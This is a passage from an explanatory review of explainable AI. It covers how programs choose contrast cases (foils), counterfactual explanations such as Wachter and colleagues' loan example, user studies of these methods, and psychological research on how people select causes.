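Besch and Gerstenberg then asked four language models released between 2023 and 2025 the same questions, with 50 runs for each vignette. Each question had three options, so a model that guessed would match the most common human choice of foil in about five of the 15 vignettes.

| Model | Vignettes in which it matched the most common human choice | Variation in its foil choices that its own hindsight answers explain |
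|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 3% |

The two small models did little or no better than guessing. The two larger ones usually chose the same foil as people, but their choices were less closely tied to their own judgements of what could have happened instead than people's were (67% for people). Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that the models follow likely sequences of words that happen to overlap with human choices.

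The results do not establish that. They show only that a model's answers to two questions were weakly related, and each model had to reply immediately with a single letter, without reasoning first. None of the four models is among the best now available, so the scores are also a poor guide to how well a current chatbot would do. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask a chatbot why something happened may need to state the foil, which is sensible whenever a misunderstanding would have serious consequences.

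### Four ways for a program to choose

Designers have mostly not tried to copy the way people infer a foil. Their programs ask the user for one, use the nearest class according to the model, cover every possible foil, or predict which foil a person would have chosen.

Comparing a program's answer with the nearest class can lead to a very different explanation than comparing it with a class people are more likely to confuse it with. Suppose Miller's arthropod program labels an animal a fly because it has all five features of a fly in his table. The nearest class is the beetle, which differs from a fly only in its number of eyes. But a person is more likely to mistake a fly for a bee.

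| Strategy | Foil | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | Whatever the user names | The differences from that type |
| Take the nearest class | Beetle | It has five eyes rather than two |
| Cover every foil | Spider, beetle and bee | All five features |
| Predict the person's choice | Bee | It has no stinger, and two wings rather than four |

Asking the questioner is the safest way to find out, but it only works if they have a definite alternative in mind. Krarup and colleagues built a system that let people question a warehouse plan. Users could specify a replacement for an action, but the 20 volunteers mostly asked the program to add an action or remove one. Krarup and colleagues accept that some users have no alternative plan and are just exploring. Miller adds that asking may be impossible in some applications, and suggests that a program could look for clues in a person's gaze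 or gestures, or in what was abnormal about the event.

Covering every foil avoids a wrong guess. When the foil is unstated, Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, combines the explanations for all valid foils. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) derives a set of foils from the structure of the arguments for and against a conclusion. But covering every foil makes the answer longer. With only three foils, the answer about the fly already includes every feature, so the user again gets a complete list.

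Even this strategy can miss the user's foil. It would miss the octopus in Miller's dialogue, for example, because octopus is not one of the program's classes.

### Taking the nearest class

Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, developed a method that works with any classifier. If the user does not name a foil, it takes the class that the model considers second most likely. The steps are as follows:

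1. Record the model's output, which is the fact.
2. Identify the foil, from the user's question or as the second most likely class.
3. Collect or generate other data points around the case and run them through the model.
4. Train a decision tree on the model's outputs to separate the foil class from everything else, giving more weight to points similar to the case.
5. Find the leaf (an end point of the tree) where the case falls.
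6. Find the closest leaf that the tree assigns to the foil, meaning the one with the fewest decisions in between.
7. Remove the decisions that lead to both leaves, and merge any remaining ones about the same feature.
8. Put the remaining conditions into words.

Like LIME, the tree imitates the model only near one case, so the same caution applies. Its explanations are usually very short. Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method on data about irises, diabetes and heart disease, with four types of model for each. The explanations contained 1.33 conditions on average, although the data sets had between 4 and 13 features. The trees' outputs agreed well with the models', scoring 0.93 out of 1 on average. For three of the four diabetes models, the method sometimes found no difference between the fact and the foil, and so gave no explanation.

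In the published example, the program labels a flower a setosa and the user asks why it is not a versicolor. The program's answer is that a versicolor would have a petal width of at most 0.8 cm and a sepal width of more than 3.3 cm. This appears to be the wrong way round, since the setosas have such narrow petals in this widely used data set, but a user who did not know irises could not tell.

Even when the user names the foil, several leaves may belong to that class, so in step 6 the program has to choose which sort of versicolor to compare the flower with. The closest leaf gives the shortest explanation, but it may cover only a few flowers or classify them badly. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the search could favour more accurate leaves, though this would make the explanations longer.

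They also admit that the second most likely class may not be the contrast the user wants, and they did not test the explanations on people. That class is useful to a developer who wants to know where the model is unsure. A lay user is more likely to be puzzled because of their own beliefs, and the model may give the alternative they expected a very low probability.

### Predicting what a person would have chosen

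*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes the foil from a separate model of how people decide. The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person such as Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities.

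The system has four parts. An expert model chooses the exercise to recommend. It gives each exercise a score:

score = w · g(person, exercise)

Here g is a list of scores for how well the exercise matches the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and w gives the weight of each match. A specialist in kinesiology, the study of human movement, compared pairs of exercises for 12 fictional people, and Buçinca and colleagues fitted the weights to the 322 comparisons. For people left out of the fitting, the model correctly predicted the specialist's choice in 86% of the pairs.

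The human model uses the same formula with different weights, fitted to 100 choices that 20 online workers made without help. The foil is the exercise the human model ranks first, or the one it ranks second if the expert model recommends the first. For Natalie, the expert model recommends pilates and the human model ranks resistance training first, so resistance training is the foil.

The contrast step then compares the two exercises on each feature, using the expert's weights:

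difference = (w × g for pilates) − (w × g for resistance training)

A positive number counts in favour of pilates and a negative one in favour of resistance training. Features on which the exercises are equal drop out of the comparison, as hairiness did for the spider and the beetle.

In the final wording step, GPT-4 receives both exercises and the lists of differences, turns them into a short text and adds general knowledge, for example that pilates lengthens the muscles. The participant reads that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie and that the AI suggests pilates. The participant also reads that resistance training may be better for building muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. A one-sided explanation of the same recommendation covers pilates' intensity, its benefits and its fit with Natalie's preferences, without mentioning another exercise.

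The human model predicts any one person's choices only roughly. Its predictions of which of two exercises a worker would prefer were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also chose the best exercise for 60% of a new set of fictional people, about twice the workers' own success rate. Averaging many people's choices had cancelled out some of their individual mistakes, but an explanation for a particular user would need to address those mistakes.

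### Does the right foil help?

Buçinca and colleagues tested the system with 628 adults in the United States. Everyone first chose exercises for five fictional people without help. They then did 14 more cases under one of five conditions, and a final five on their own. The score on those last five measured how much they had learned about choosing exercises.

One group had no AI, and one received one-sided explanations. Two groups saw contrastive explanations before deciding, one with the predicted foil and the other with a random foil. The last group decided first and then saw an explanation comparing the AI's suggestion with their own choice, or a one-sided explanation if the two matched.

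The table gives the share of correct answers on the final five cases, adjusted for how well people did on the first five. It also shows how often people followed the AI's suggestion when it was wrong.

| Condition | Final score | Followed wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 0.47 | 58% |
| Contrastive, person's own choice as foil | 0.43 | 59% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 0.41 | 54% |
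| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | 58% |
| No AI | 0.32 | n/a |

People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who received one-sided explanations (p = 0.02), though the difference was modest, less than half a question out of five. All three kinds of contrastive explanation produced significantly more learning than no AI, but one-sided explanations did not.

This is good evidence that a contrastive explanation with a plausible foil can teach people more than a one-sided one. It is much less clear whether the foil has to be the right one. If people learn from a contrastive explanation because it addresses the alternative they had in mind, a random foil should do clearly worse than a predicted one. But the predicted foil's advantage was only marginal (p = 0.09) and could be due to chance.

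The averages do differ in the direction the theory predicts. A random foil improved on the one-sided explanation by only 0.02, and the predicted foil added another 0.06. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually met some of the person's needs, so it was still worth comparing. They expect a bigger difference in a field such as medicine, where a random treatment would often be absurd. They also think a model of each individual would predict better foils than their model of the average person.

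The group whose own choices served as foils had the most accurate foils possible, but it scored slightly lower than the group with predicted foils, though not significantly so. It also did not learn significantly more than people who received one-sided explanations. This comparison is not an entirely fair test of the theory, because the group also received its explanations at a different time, and some of those explanations were one-sided. Still, the theory suggests that using the person's real foil should clearly help, and the experiment did not find a clear benefit.

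The study also did not give any group the expert model's second choice as the foil, even though Buçinca and colleagues criticise earlier methods for taking the foil from the model. When they compared the two methods on new fictional people, the predicted foil matched the expert model's second choice about 63% of the time. The simpler method of using that second choice might have worked almost as well, at least for this task.

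The final score, too, measures something other than understanding of the AI. Participants learned which exercises suit which people, and they could have done so without understanding any better how the program reached its recommendations. In this study, the program's reasons came from an expert and were largely correct. But when a model relies on something irrelevant, such as snow in a photograph of a wolf, a clear contrast might teach users to make the same mistake.

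### What the foil did to people's decisions

While they had the AI's help, people chose the right exercise 56% of the time with the predicted foil, 57% when they had decided first and 58% with one-sided explanations. These differences were not significant, so there was no sign that the extra learning reduced accuracy. All three groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion, because Buçinca and colleagues had set the AI to be right in ten of the 14 cases.

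Contrastive explanations did not make people better at rejecting bad advice either. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI. The study's design made it hard for contrast to help in these cases. The AI's wrong suggestion was the most likely mistake according to the human model, and the predicted foil was another wrong answer, so the explanation gave reasons for choosing one wrong answer over another. A foil better than the AI's suggestion might have alerted people to the error, but the study did not include one.

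Deciding first did not protect people from the AI's errors, although earlier studies had found that it makes them less likely to follow wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people are especially persuaded by an explanation of why their own choice is worse. If so, identifying the alternative a user really has in mind makes a program more convincing, whether or not it is right.

Naming a foil in the explanation also made participants more likely to choose it when they rejected the AI's suggestion. This happened about as often with random foils as with predicted ones. Participants in both groups had read that many people would choose the foil, which was false for many of the random foils. A program that guesses the foil may therefore introduce an alternative the user had not considered.

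The benefits were uneven. Among people who saw the predicted foil, those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-mindedness reached 0.52 on the final cases, and those who scored low reached 0.42. High scorers are more inclined to weigh evidence against their own views, which is roughly what a reader must do to use a contrastive explanation.

People's feelings about the task depended more on when the explanation came than on which foil it used. Those who saw a contrastive explanation before deciding, whichever foil it used, felt freer in their choices than those who got a one-sided explanation. People who decided first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent and less free than those who saw a predicted foil before deciding. They also felt less connection with the AI, a measure that included trust and whether they would like to use it again.

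This is a drawback of asking users for their foil, but it may apply only when every decision leads to a correction. In the system Krarup and colleagues built, users name an alternative when they want to explore it, and the program shows them what would follow. Buçinca and colleagues did not test a system that lets users decide whether to name a foil.

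## Counterfactual explanations and how people reason with them

When a bank refuses someone a loan, the foil is rarely in doubt. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused instead of approving, and usually also what would have made it approve. A counterfactual explanation answers the second question. By 2023 researchers had published more than 125 methods for producing such explanations. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) suggest in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* that Miller's review convinced the field that counterfactual explanations were important.

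### The nearest input with a different output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that counterfactuals could help people affected by a decision to understand it, contest it and get a better one next time, without knowing how the model works inside. They did not think European data protection law gave anyone a binding right to an explanation, but proposed that companies provide counterfactuals anyway.

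Their method searches for an input x′ that is as close as possible to the person's actual input x and gives the output y′ that the person wants:

minimise λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, which stays fixed. The first term penalizes distance from the target output, and the second penalizes distance from the person's actual circumstances. The program repeats the search with increasing values of λ, which raise the first penalty, until the output is close enough to the target.

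For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggested adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = sum over features of |change in the feature| / MAD of the feature

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values for a feature and the middle value. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

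Suppose a bank calculates a score for each applicant and approves loans at 3 or above:

score = income in thousands / 10 − 2 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 40,000 and one missed payment scores 4 − 2 = 2, so the bank refuses her. In this example, the MAD is 20,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. Missed payments come only in whole numbers, and any score of 3 or more meets the target. With λ = 1, the search stops at an income of 47,500 and a score of 2.75, because a higher income would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty. With λ = 10, it stops at 49,750, and as λ grows, the income approaches 50,000. The program can then output the explanation that the bank would have approved the loan if her income had been 50,000.

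### One refusal, several explanations

The bank would also have approved the loan if the applicant had not missed a payment. Which explanation she receives depends on the distance measure, and so on the bank's other customers:

| Change | New score | Distance if the MAD of income is 20,000 | Distance if it is 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 50,000 instead of 40,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| No missed payment instead of one | 4 | 1 | 1 |

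The program's explanation is about her income if customers' incomes vary widely, and about the missed payment if their incomes are similar, even though neither she nor the formula has changed. Wachter and colleagues accept that no single measure suits every case, and think that giving a person several counterfactuals will often be more informative.

Neither change is easy to make. She would need a 25% rise to reach 50,000, and she can't go back and make the payment on time. Wachter and colleagues' own results include a worse case. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then looked for changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. At first the method produced meaningless values for race, such as fractions. Once they restricted race to the two values in the data,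 the method changed two Black students' race to white as well as raising their exam scores. It did not change the race of any of the three white students in the example.

No student can act on a counterfactual that changes their race, but it shows that the prediction depended on race, which could be grounds for contesting it. Likewise, the applicant cannot undo the missed payment, but knowing that it affected the decision is useful if the bank recorded it by mistake. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, the counterfactual about income does not show that the missed payment made no difference.

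People may also infer more from a counterfactual than it states. An applicant who hears that 50,000 would have been enough will probably assume that 55,000 would be too. She is right under this bank's formula, but *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that such natural inferences can be false for a complex model. She may also raise her income by changing jobs, which could alter other things a real bank considers, such as her time with her employer. Wachter and colleagues' method treats features as independent. They defended this by arguing that an accurate causal model is hard to build and even harder to convey to lay people.

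In 2018 Amit Dhurandhar and colleagues at IBM developed a related method that looks for things missing from the input that would have changed the output if present. They called these pertinent negatives. For example, a doctor may diagnose flu rather than pneumonia partly because the patient has no chills. For an applicant with an income of 40,000 and a clean record, missed payments are a pertinent negative, because one would have lowered her score from 4 to 2.

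### Which events people mentally undo

Psychologists were studying counterfactual thoughts decades before researchers in explainable AI did. People tend to have such thoughts after something bad happens. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) says that thoughts such as "I would have got high marks if I had studied more" help people prepare for the future.

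People find it much easier to imagine some events having happened differently than others. In a well-known 1982 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a man who died in a car crash on his way home from work. In one version he had taken an unusual route, and in the other he had left at an unusual time. People who imagined how he might have survived were much more likely to change his route or departure time when that detail was unusual.

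Later experiments found two more tendencies. People prefer to mentally undo events that someone could control. If a man gets home late, they more readily undo his decision to stop at a bar than a blocked road. They also prefer to undo recent events. If two people each toss a coin and win a prize only if the results match, they lose when the first tosses heads and the second tails. A different result on either toss would have won the prize, but people more readily imagine the second toss changing.

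When people imagine how an outcome could have been avoided, they often change an event other than the one they consider its cause. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a crash that people blame on a drunk driver, but imagine the victim avoiding by taking a different route home.

Ruth Byrne, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, has argued that the algorithms ignore much of this research. Celar and Byrne object that designers rely on intuition rather than psychological evidence when they say that a good counterfactual is close to the original, changes few features or is easy to act on. Wachter and colleagues' distance measure does not reflect whether an event was abnormal, controllable or recent. If the loan applicant had paid on time for years and then forgot last month's payment, she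 would probably think "if only I had paid", but the program's explanation might be about her income.

Copying people's habits would not always produce better advice, though. She can easily imagine having remembered the payment, because forgetting it was unusual, recent and under her control, but she can't undo it now. The psychology is more useful for predicting which explanation will seem natural to her than for finding one she can use.

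### How many of the methods people have tested

Keane and colleagues reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, which described 100 distinct methods. A user study of some kind appeared in 36 of the papers. Researchers tested their own method on people in only 25 papers, and only seven papers included a user study comparing that method with another. Many of the user studies had few participants or used inappropriate statistics.

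The 25% is close to the 22% that Nauta and colleagues found for new explainable AI methods in general. Researchers who chose counterfactuals because they were supposed to suit human thinking were therefore hardly more likely than others to check whether counterfactuals did so. The count is old, but papers from 2025 still rely on it. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) give 7% as the share of papers on new methods with any user evaluation, but they probably misread the figure for comparisons.

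Design assumptions did not always hold when researchers tested them. Keane and colleagues report a series of studies in which people rated explanations with two or three feature changes much higher than those with one, yet many methods try to change as few features as possible.

### The blood-alcohol experiments

A counterfactual explanation needs to do better than no explanation, and ideally better than stating a cause. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared all three in *Features of Explainability*. They showed 127 people the output of an imaginary app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features: units drunk, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person had a full stomach.

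Participants first judged 40 cases. After each, they saw the app's answer with a counterfactual explanation (with 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit), a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units") or only a description ("John is over the limit"). They then judged 40 new cases without feedback and rated their satisfaction and trust. The accuracy figures below cover both sets of cases.

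| Group | People | Correct | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People given counterfactual explanations were significantly more accurate than those given descriptions (p = 0.003), but not significantly more than those given causal explanations (p = 0.245). They were also more satisfied and trusting than the causal group, but did not differ significantly from the description group on either rating. The difference from the causal group may therefore be due as much to people disliking causal explanations as to their liking counterfactual ones.

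The causal explanations were not very informative. "Because he drank 4 units" repeats a number already on the screen, whereas the counterfactual adds that 3 units would have been within the limit. This extra information could account for both the better ratings and the slightly higher accuracy.

Accuracy depended more on the type of feature. Whichever explanation they had seen, people improved between the first and second sets of cases on gender and stomach fullness, which have two values each, but not on units, weight or time. Warren and colleagues suggest that "change your credit score from bad to good" may be easier to understand than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6. In *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems*, Warren, Byrne and Keane (2023) added a second experiment with 211 people and found the same split between ratings and accuracy.

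Celar and Byrne made the two kinds of explanation more alike by leaving out the numbers. They worded the counterfactuals as "if she had drunk fewer units" and the causal explanations as "because she drank few units". Half the participants used the alcohol app, and the other half used a fictional chemical safety app, which presented the same cases under unfamiliar technical names. Everyone rated the explanations for 16 cases and then judged 16 new cases.

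| Experiment | People | Were counterfactuals rated more helpful than causal explanations? | Did they lead to more accurate answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: predict the app's decision | 177 | Yes | No |
| 2: make one's own decision | 173 | Not significantly (p = 0.068) | Yes |
| 3a: predict an app that is always wrong | 184 | No | No |
| 3b: make one's own decision with that app | 186 | Not significantly (p = 0.06) | No |

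In the second experiment, participants imagined that the details were their own and said whether they would be prepared to drive or to handle the chemical. An answer counted as accurate if it agreed with the app. Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy overall, but only because of cases where the person was under the limit or the chemical was safe. In those cases, people who had seen counterfactuals were about 15 percentage points more accurate than those who had seen causal explanations, but they were about 8 points less accurate in the dangerous cases.

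Celar and Byrne think people learn most from an explanation that mentions the bad outcome, as a counterfactual does when the real outcome was good. But the same pattern would appear if counterfactuals had simply made people more willing to drive. Either reading fits poorly with the usual argument for counterfactuals, which is about people who had a bad outcome, such as a refused loan.

When the app was always wrong, the type of explanation made no significant difference. In that case, people using the alcohol app predicted its decisions correctly only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, apparently because they relied on what they already knew about drinking.

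Later papers describe these results in conflicting ways. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, write that Warren and colleagues found that counterfactual explanations improved predictive accuracy more than causal ones. Gyevnar and colleagues, citing Celar and Byrne, say that counterfactuals are more effective at helping users predict a system, although participants in their own study rated counterfactual explanations of driving below those that cited a purpose. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), says more cautiously that counterfactual explanations "slightly improve upon" causal ones.

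The original experiments support only the thesis as worded, and weakly. In the 2022 study, accuracy rose in the expected order, from descriptions to causal explanations to counterfactuals, but the difference between the last two was small enough to be due to chance. Celar and Byrne found no difference when people predicted the app's decisions. Counterfactuals therefore seem to help people predict a simple system better than no explanation does, but there is no good evidence that they help more than causal explanations. People may prefer counterfactuals partly because counterfactuals make them feel they understand the system better than their predictions show.

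### Whether the nearest change is the one people want

More recent studies have tested the assumption that a smaller change makes a better explanation. Choudhury and colleagues showed 20 online workers 20 refused loan applications, each with two sets of changes that would have led to approval, and asked which set was more acceptable. The workers chose the set with the smaller changes in 63.81% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

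Choudhury and colleagues also weighted each feature by how hard they thought it would be to change, and they used only pairs in which the weighted and unweighted distances disagreed. These pairs were unusually difficult, so 63.81% probably understates how often people prefer the nearer change in general. The weighted distances predicted participants' preferences less well than the unweighted ones. One participant, for instance, would rather have moved from a private employer to the government than asked for a smaller loan.

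In a second study, with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues estimated weights for each person separately. They also assumed that each person has a limit for every feature and rejects any explanation that goes beyond it. This model predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy. A bank should therefore ask applicants what they are able and willing to change before searching for a counterfactual. However, the participants in this study were judging imaginary applications and did not have to make the changes.

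In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested distance and six other automatic measures, including the number of features changed and how closely the result resembled real data. They asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. The measures were generally only weakly related to the ratings, the relationships varied between data sets, and combining more measures did not reliably improve predictions. The study had only 25 to 30 explanations per data set, so it could reliably detect only strong relationships. It shows that none of these measures can stand in for a user's opinion, but it does not show that they are worthless.

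Other researchers have used counterfactuals that give a range instead of a single value. A program could tell the loan applicant that any income from 50,000 to 70,000 would have been enough, so the applicant would also know that 55,000 would do. Röber and colleagues compared such ranges with single-point counterfactuals, feature attributions and no explanation. Their 236 participants estimated house prices after seeing a description of the house and an AI's estimate.

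Participants who saw ranges came significantly closer to the true price than those who saw no explanation. For the single-point group, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.079). Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, yet they conclude that ranges are clearly superior. Closeness to the true price is also a doubtful measure of understanding. The AI was usually more accurate than the participants, so they could have improved just by staying near its estimate.

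A later part of the study tested understanding more directly by asking participants to predict the AI's estimates for new houses. No type of explanation made their predictions significantly better than those of participants who had received no explanation. When participants could set the price themselves or let the AI do it, those who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than those who had received no explanation, but only when they could see all the details of the house.

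## How people choose a few causes out of many

Programs that search for the nearest counterfactual keep an explanation short by penalising every change to the input. People also have to keep their explanations short, because almost any event has more causes than anyone could list. Miller mentions a diagram that Hilton drew of Kahneman and Tversky's story about the fatal car crash. The story is a few paragraphs long, but the diagram contains over 20 events and 30 causes.

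Knowing all the causes of an event doesn't settle which ones to mention. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, give the example of a forest fire that needed both a lightning strike and oxygen in the air. Most people would say that the lightning caused the fire. But someone could understand exactly how the fire started and have no opinion about which was more of a cause. Naming a foil narrows the choice but can still leave several differences to choose from.

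### Which causes people mention

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought people pick out as the cause whatever departs from the normal course of events. Oxygen is normally in the air, so nobody mentions it after a forest fire. But if a fire breaks out in a laboratory where staff were trying to keep oxygen out, people will say the oxygen caused it. In 1986 Hilton and another psychologist, Ben Slugoski, proposed a similar account to replace explanation by covariation.

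Behaviour can also be abnormal because it is improper. Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne told people about a man who made several stops on his way home, including one to visit his parents and one to buy a burger, and asked what had caused the outcome. People were more likely to name the stops they considered inappropriate, such as the one for the burger.

People also tend to cite causes close to the event. If asked why a light came on, they say that someone flipped the switch and don't mention the electrician who installed it. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants played a teacher choosing exam questions. They chose easier questions if the students had already studied, apparently because they expected to be blamed more for a hard exam when their choice came last.

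A deliberate human act often ends the search for causes. In an example from Hart and Honoré, one man drops a cigarette in some bracken, and just as the flames are dying, another man pours petrol on them. The second man caused the forest fire, and few people would trace it back to the first. A deliberate act can also matter more than how close an event is to the outcome. In the experiment about the man who got home late, when people imagined a different outcome, they usually removed his stop at a bar, wherever it came in the sequence of delays. However, people don't always blame the event they remove.

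The contrast implied by a question further narrows which causes people choose. In Chin-Parker and Cantelon's work on categories, people asked to describe a robot listed many of its features, while people asked to explain why it belonged to its category mostly mentioned the features that distinguished that category from others.

### The preference for a single cause

If different combinations of causes could account for the same event, people tend to favour the one with the fewest causes. Lombrozo (2007) measured this preference in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* by asking students about an imaginary alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms. Of two other diseases, one caused only the sore minttels and the other only the spots. When students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the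 most satisfying explanation.

That could simply be good reasoning, since an alien is more likely to have one rare disease than two. Lombrozo therefore told 144 other students how many aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50 aliens, but the numbers for the other two varied between groups of students. In the most extreme group, they were 610 and 620, so about 504 aliens would have both, ten times the number with the single disease. Another 108 students learned the frequencies by watching aliens take a test for each disease.

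| Having the two diseases, compared with the one | Chose the single disease after reading the numbers | Chose it after watching the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifteenth as likely | 94% | 96% |
| Slightly more likely (10 to 9) | 89% | 59% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 61% | n/a |
| Twice as likely | 67% | 56% |
| Ten times as likely | 39% | 41% |

If everyone had chosen the more likely explanation, every figure below the first row would be zero. Students who read the numbers behaved as if the single disease had started out about four times as likely as the pair (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). For those who watched the tests, the factor was about two. Both groups took the frequencies into account, but most students chose two causes only when they were much more probable than one.

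When the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, students who had watched the tests and still chose the single disease also overestimated how common it was. They estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was 7%.

Most of the preference for the single disease disappeared when Lombrozo calculated for the students how many aliens had each combination. When the pair of diseases was 1.5 times as likely, 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% before. People seem to rely on simplicity when they can't easily work out the probabilities.

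The preference for simple explanations also depends on how causes and effects are connected. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference was strongest when there were two independent effects to explain, as with Treda's symptoms. It was modest when people chose between one cause and two causes that jointly produced a single effect, and in a third arrangement people preferred the more complex explanation. A refused loan is a single effect, so Lombrozo's factor of four may be too high for it.

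In the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, a coherent explanation is simple, accounts for much of the evidence and fits a person's other beliefs. To test the theory, Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told people that a woman called Cheryl was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. People thought pregnancy a better explanation than a combination of mononucleosis, a lack of exercise and a virus. But Lombrozo points out that three separate causes are also less probable than one pregnancy. She adds that Thagard's theory predicts that people will prefer the single disease whatever the frequencies, but her students did not always do so.

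Lombrozo's later review, *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, concludes that people favour explanations that are broad as well as simple. Williams and colleagues found a drawback to looking for a broad pattern when they asked some people to explain why examples belonged to a category and others just to think aloud. The explainers became better at classifying items that fitted the pattern but worse at classifying exceptions.

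In Lombrozo's experiment, the doctor doesn't know which diseases the alien Treda has. A program explaining its own output can usually identify what contributed to it, but must still select how much of that to mention. Hilton distinguished "discounting", which is doubting that something was a cause, from "backgrounding", which is leaving out a cause one accepts. Lombrozo's results are about discounting, so they are a better guide to which explanations users will believe than to which true causes a program should leave out.

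### When people prefer the ordinary cause

Hart and Honoré's rule has an exception. *Inference From Explanation*, by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, describes an earlier experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard in which participants watched video clips of two balls rolling towards a third. Each of the two first had to pass a block. One block let a ball through 80% of the time, and the other 20%. After ten clips, participants saw both balls get through and the third ball go through a gate, and chose which of the two to name as the reason. If it took both balls to move the third, participants named the one that had been unlikely to get through. If either ball would have been enough, they named the one that had been likely to get through.

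Quillien and Lucas's model predicts both results. In their account, people imagine many ways the situation could have gone, and call something the cause if it correlates strongly with the outcome across those imagined cases. They tend to imagine cases that are both probable and close to what really happened:

chance of imagining a value = s × (1 if it really happened, 0 if not) + (1 − s) × its usual probability

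The higher s is, the closer people stay to the actual events. A value of 0.73 best fitted the judgements in Quillien and Lucas's experiments.

In their example, Alice draws a ball from each of two boxes. One ball in ten in the first box is green, and four in ten in the second are blue. She draws a green ball and a blue ball and wins. The chance that someone looking back imagines her drawing green is 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.757. For blue it is 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.838. Multiplying these chances gives the number of imagined rounds of each kind:

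| Imagined draw | Rounds out of 1,000 | If she needs both colours | If either colour is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and blue | 634 | Wins | Wins |
| Green only | 123 | Loses | Wins |
| Blue only | 204 | Loses | Wins |
| Neither | 39 | Loses | Loses |
| **Correlation of green with winning** | | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| **Correlation of blue with winning** | | 0.58 | 0.46 |

If Alice needs both colours to win, she wins 84% of the imagined rounds in which she draws green and 76% of those in which she draws blue. Green correlates more strongly with winning, so people should say that she won because of the green ball, which is rarer. If either colour is enough, Alice usually wins even without green because she still draws blue. Blue then correlates more strongly with winning, so people should cite the blue ball, which is more common.

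The model fitted people's average judgements well in nine earlier datasets. In one of them, participants rated how much each state Joe Biden won in 2020 caused him to win the presidency. A rival model, which scores a cause by how necessary and how sufficient it was, also fitted the earlier data well. Quillien and Lucas therefore ran four new experiments, most of them with three or more possible causes, and the results favoured their own model.

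People's ideas of what is normal or proper affect which cause they cite. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, the philosopher James Woodward argues that selecting a cause is only one kind of causal judgement, and that the influence of social norms on it doesn't make causal claims in general any less objective. For example, the oxygen contributed to the forest fire whether or not anyone cites it as a cause.

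### What listeners infer from the choice

Listeners seem to know how speakers choose which causes to mention, and to learn from the choice. In an example from Kirfel and colleagues, Suzy has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She knows one well and the other badly, but her flatmate has forgotten which. Suzy then says she got in because she passed anatomy. The flatmate can infer that anatomy was her weak subject, because Suzy would have mentioned physiology if she had been expected to pass anatomy.

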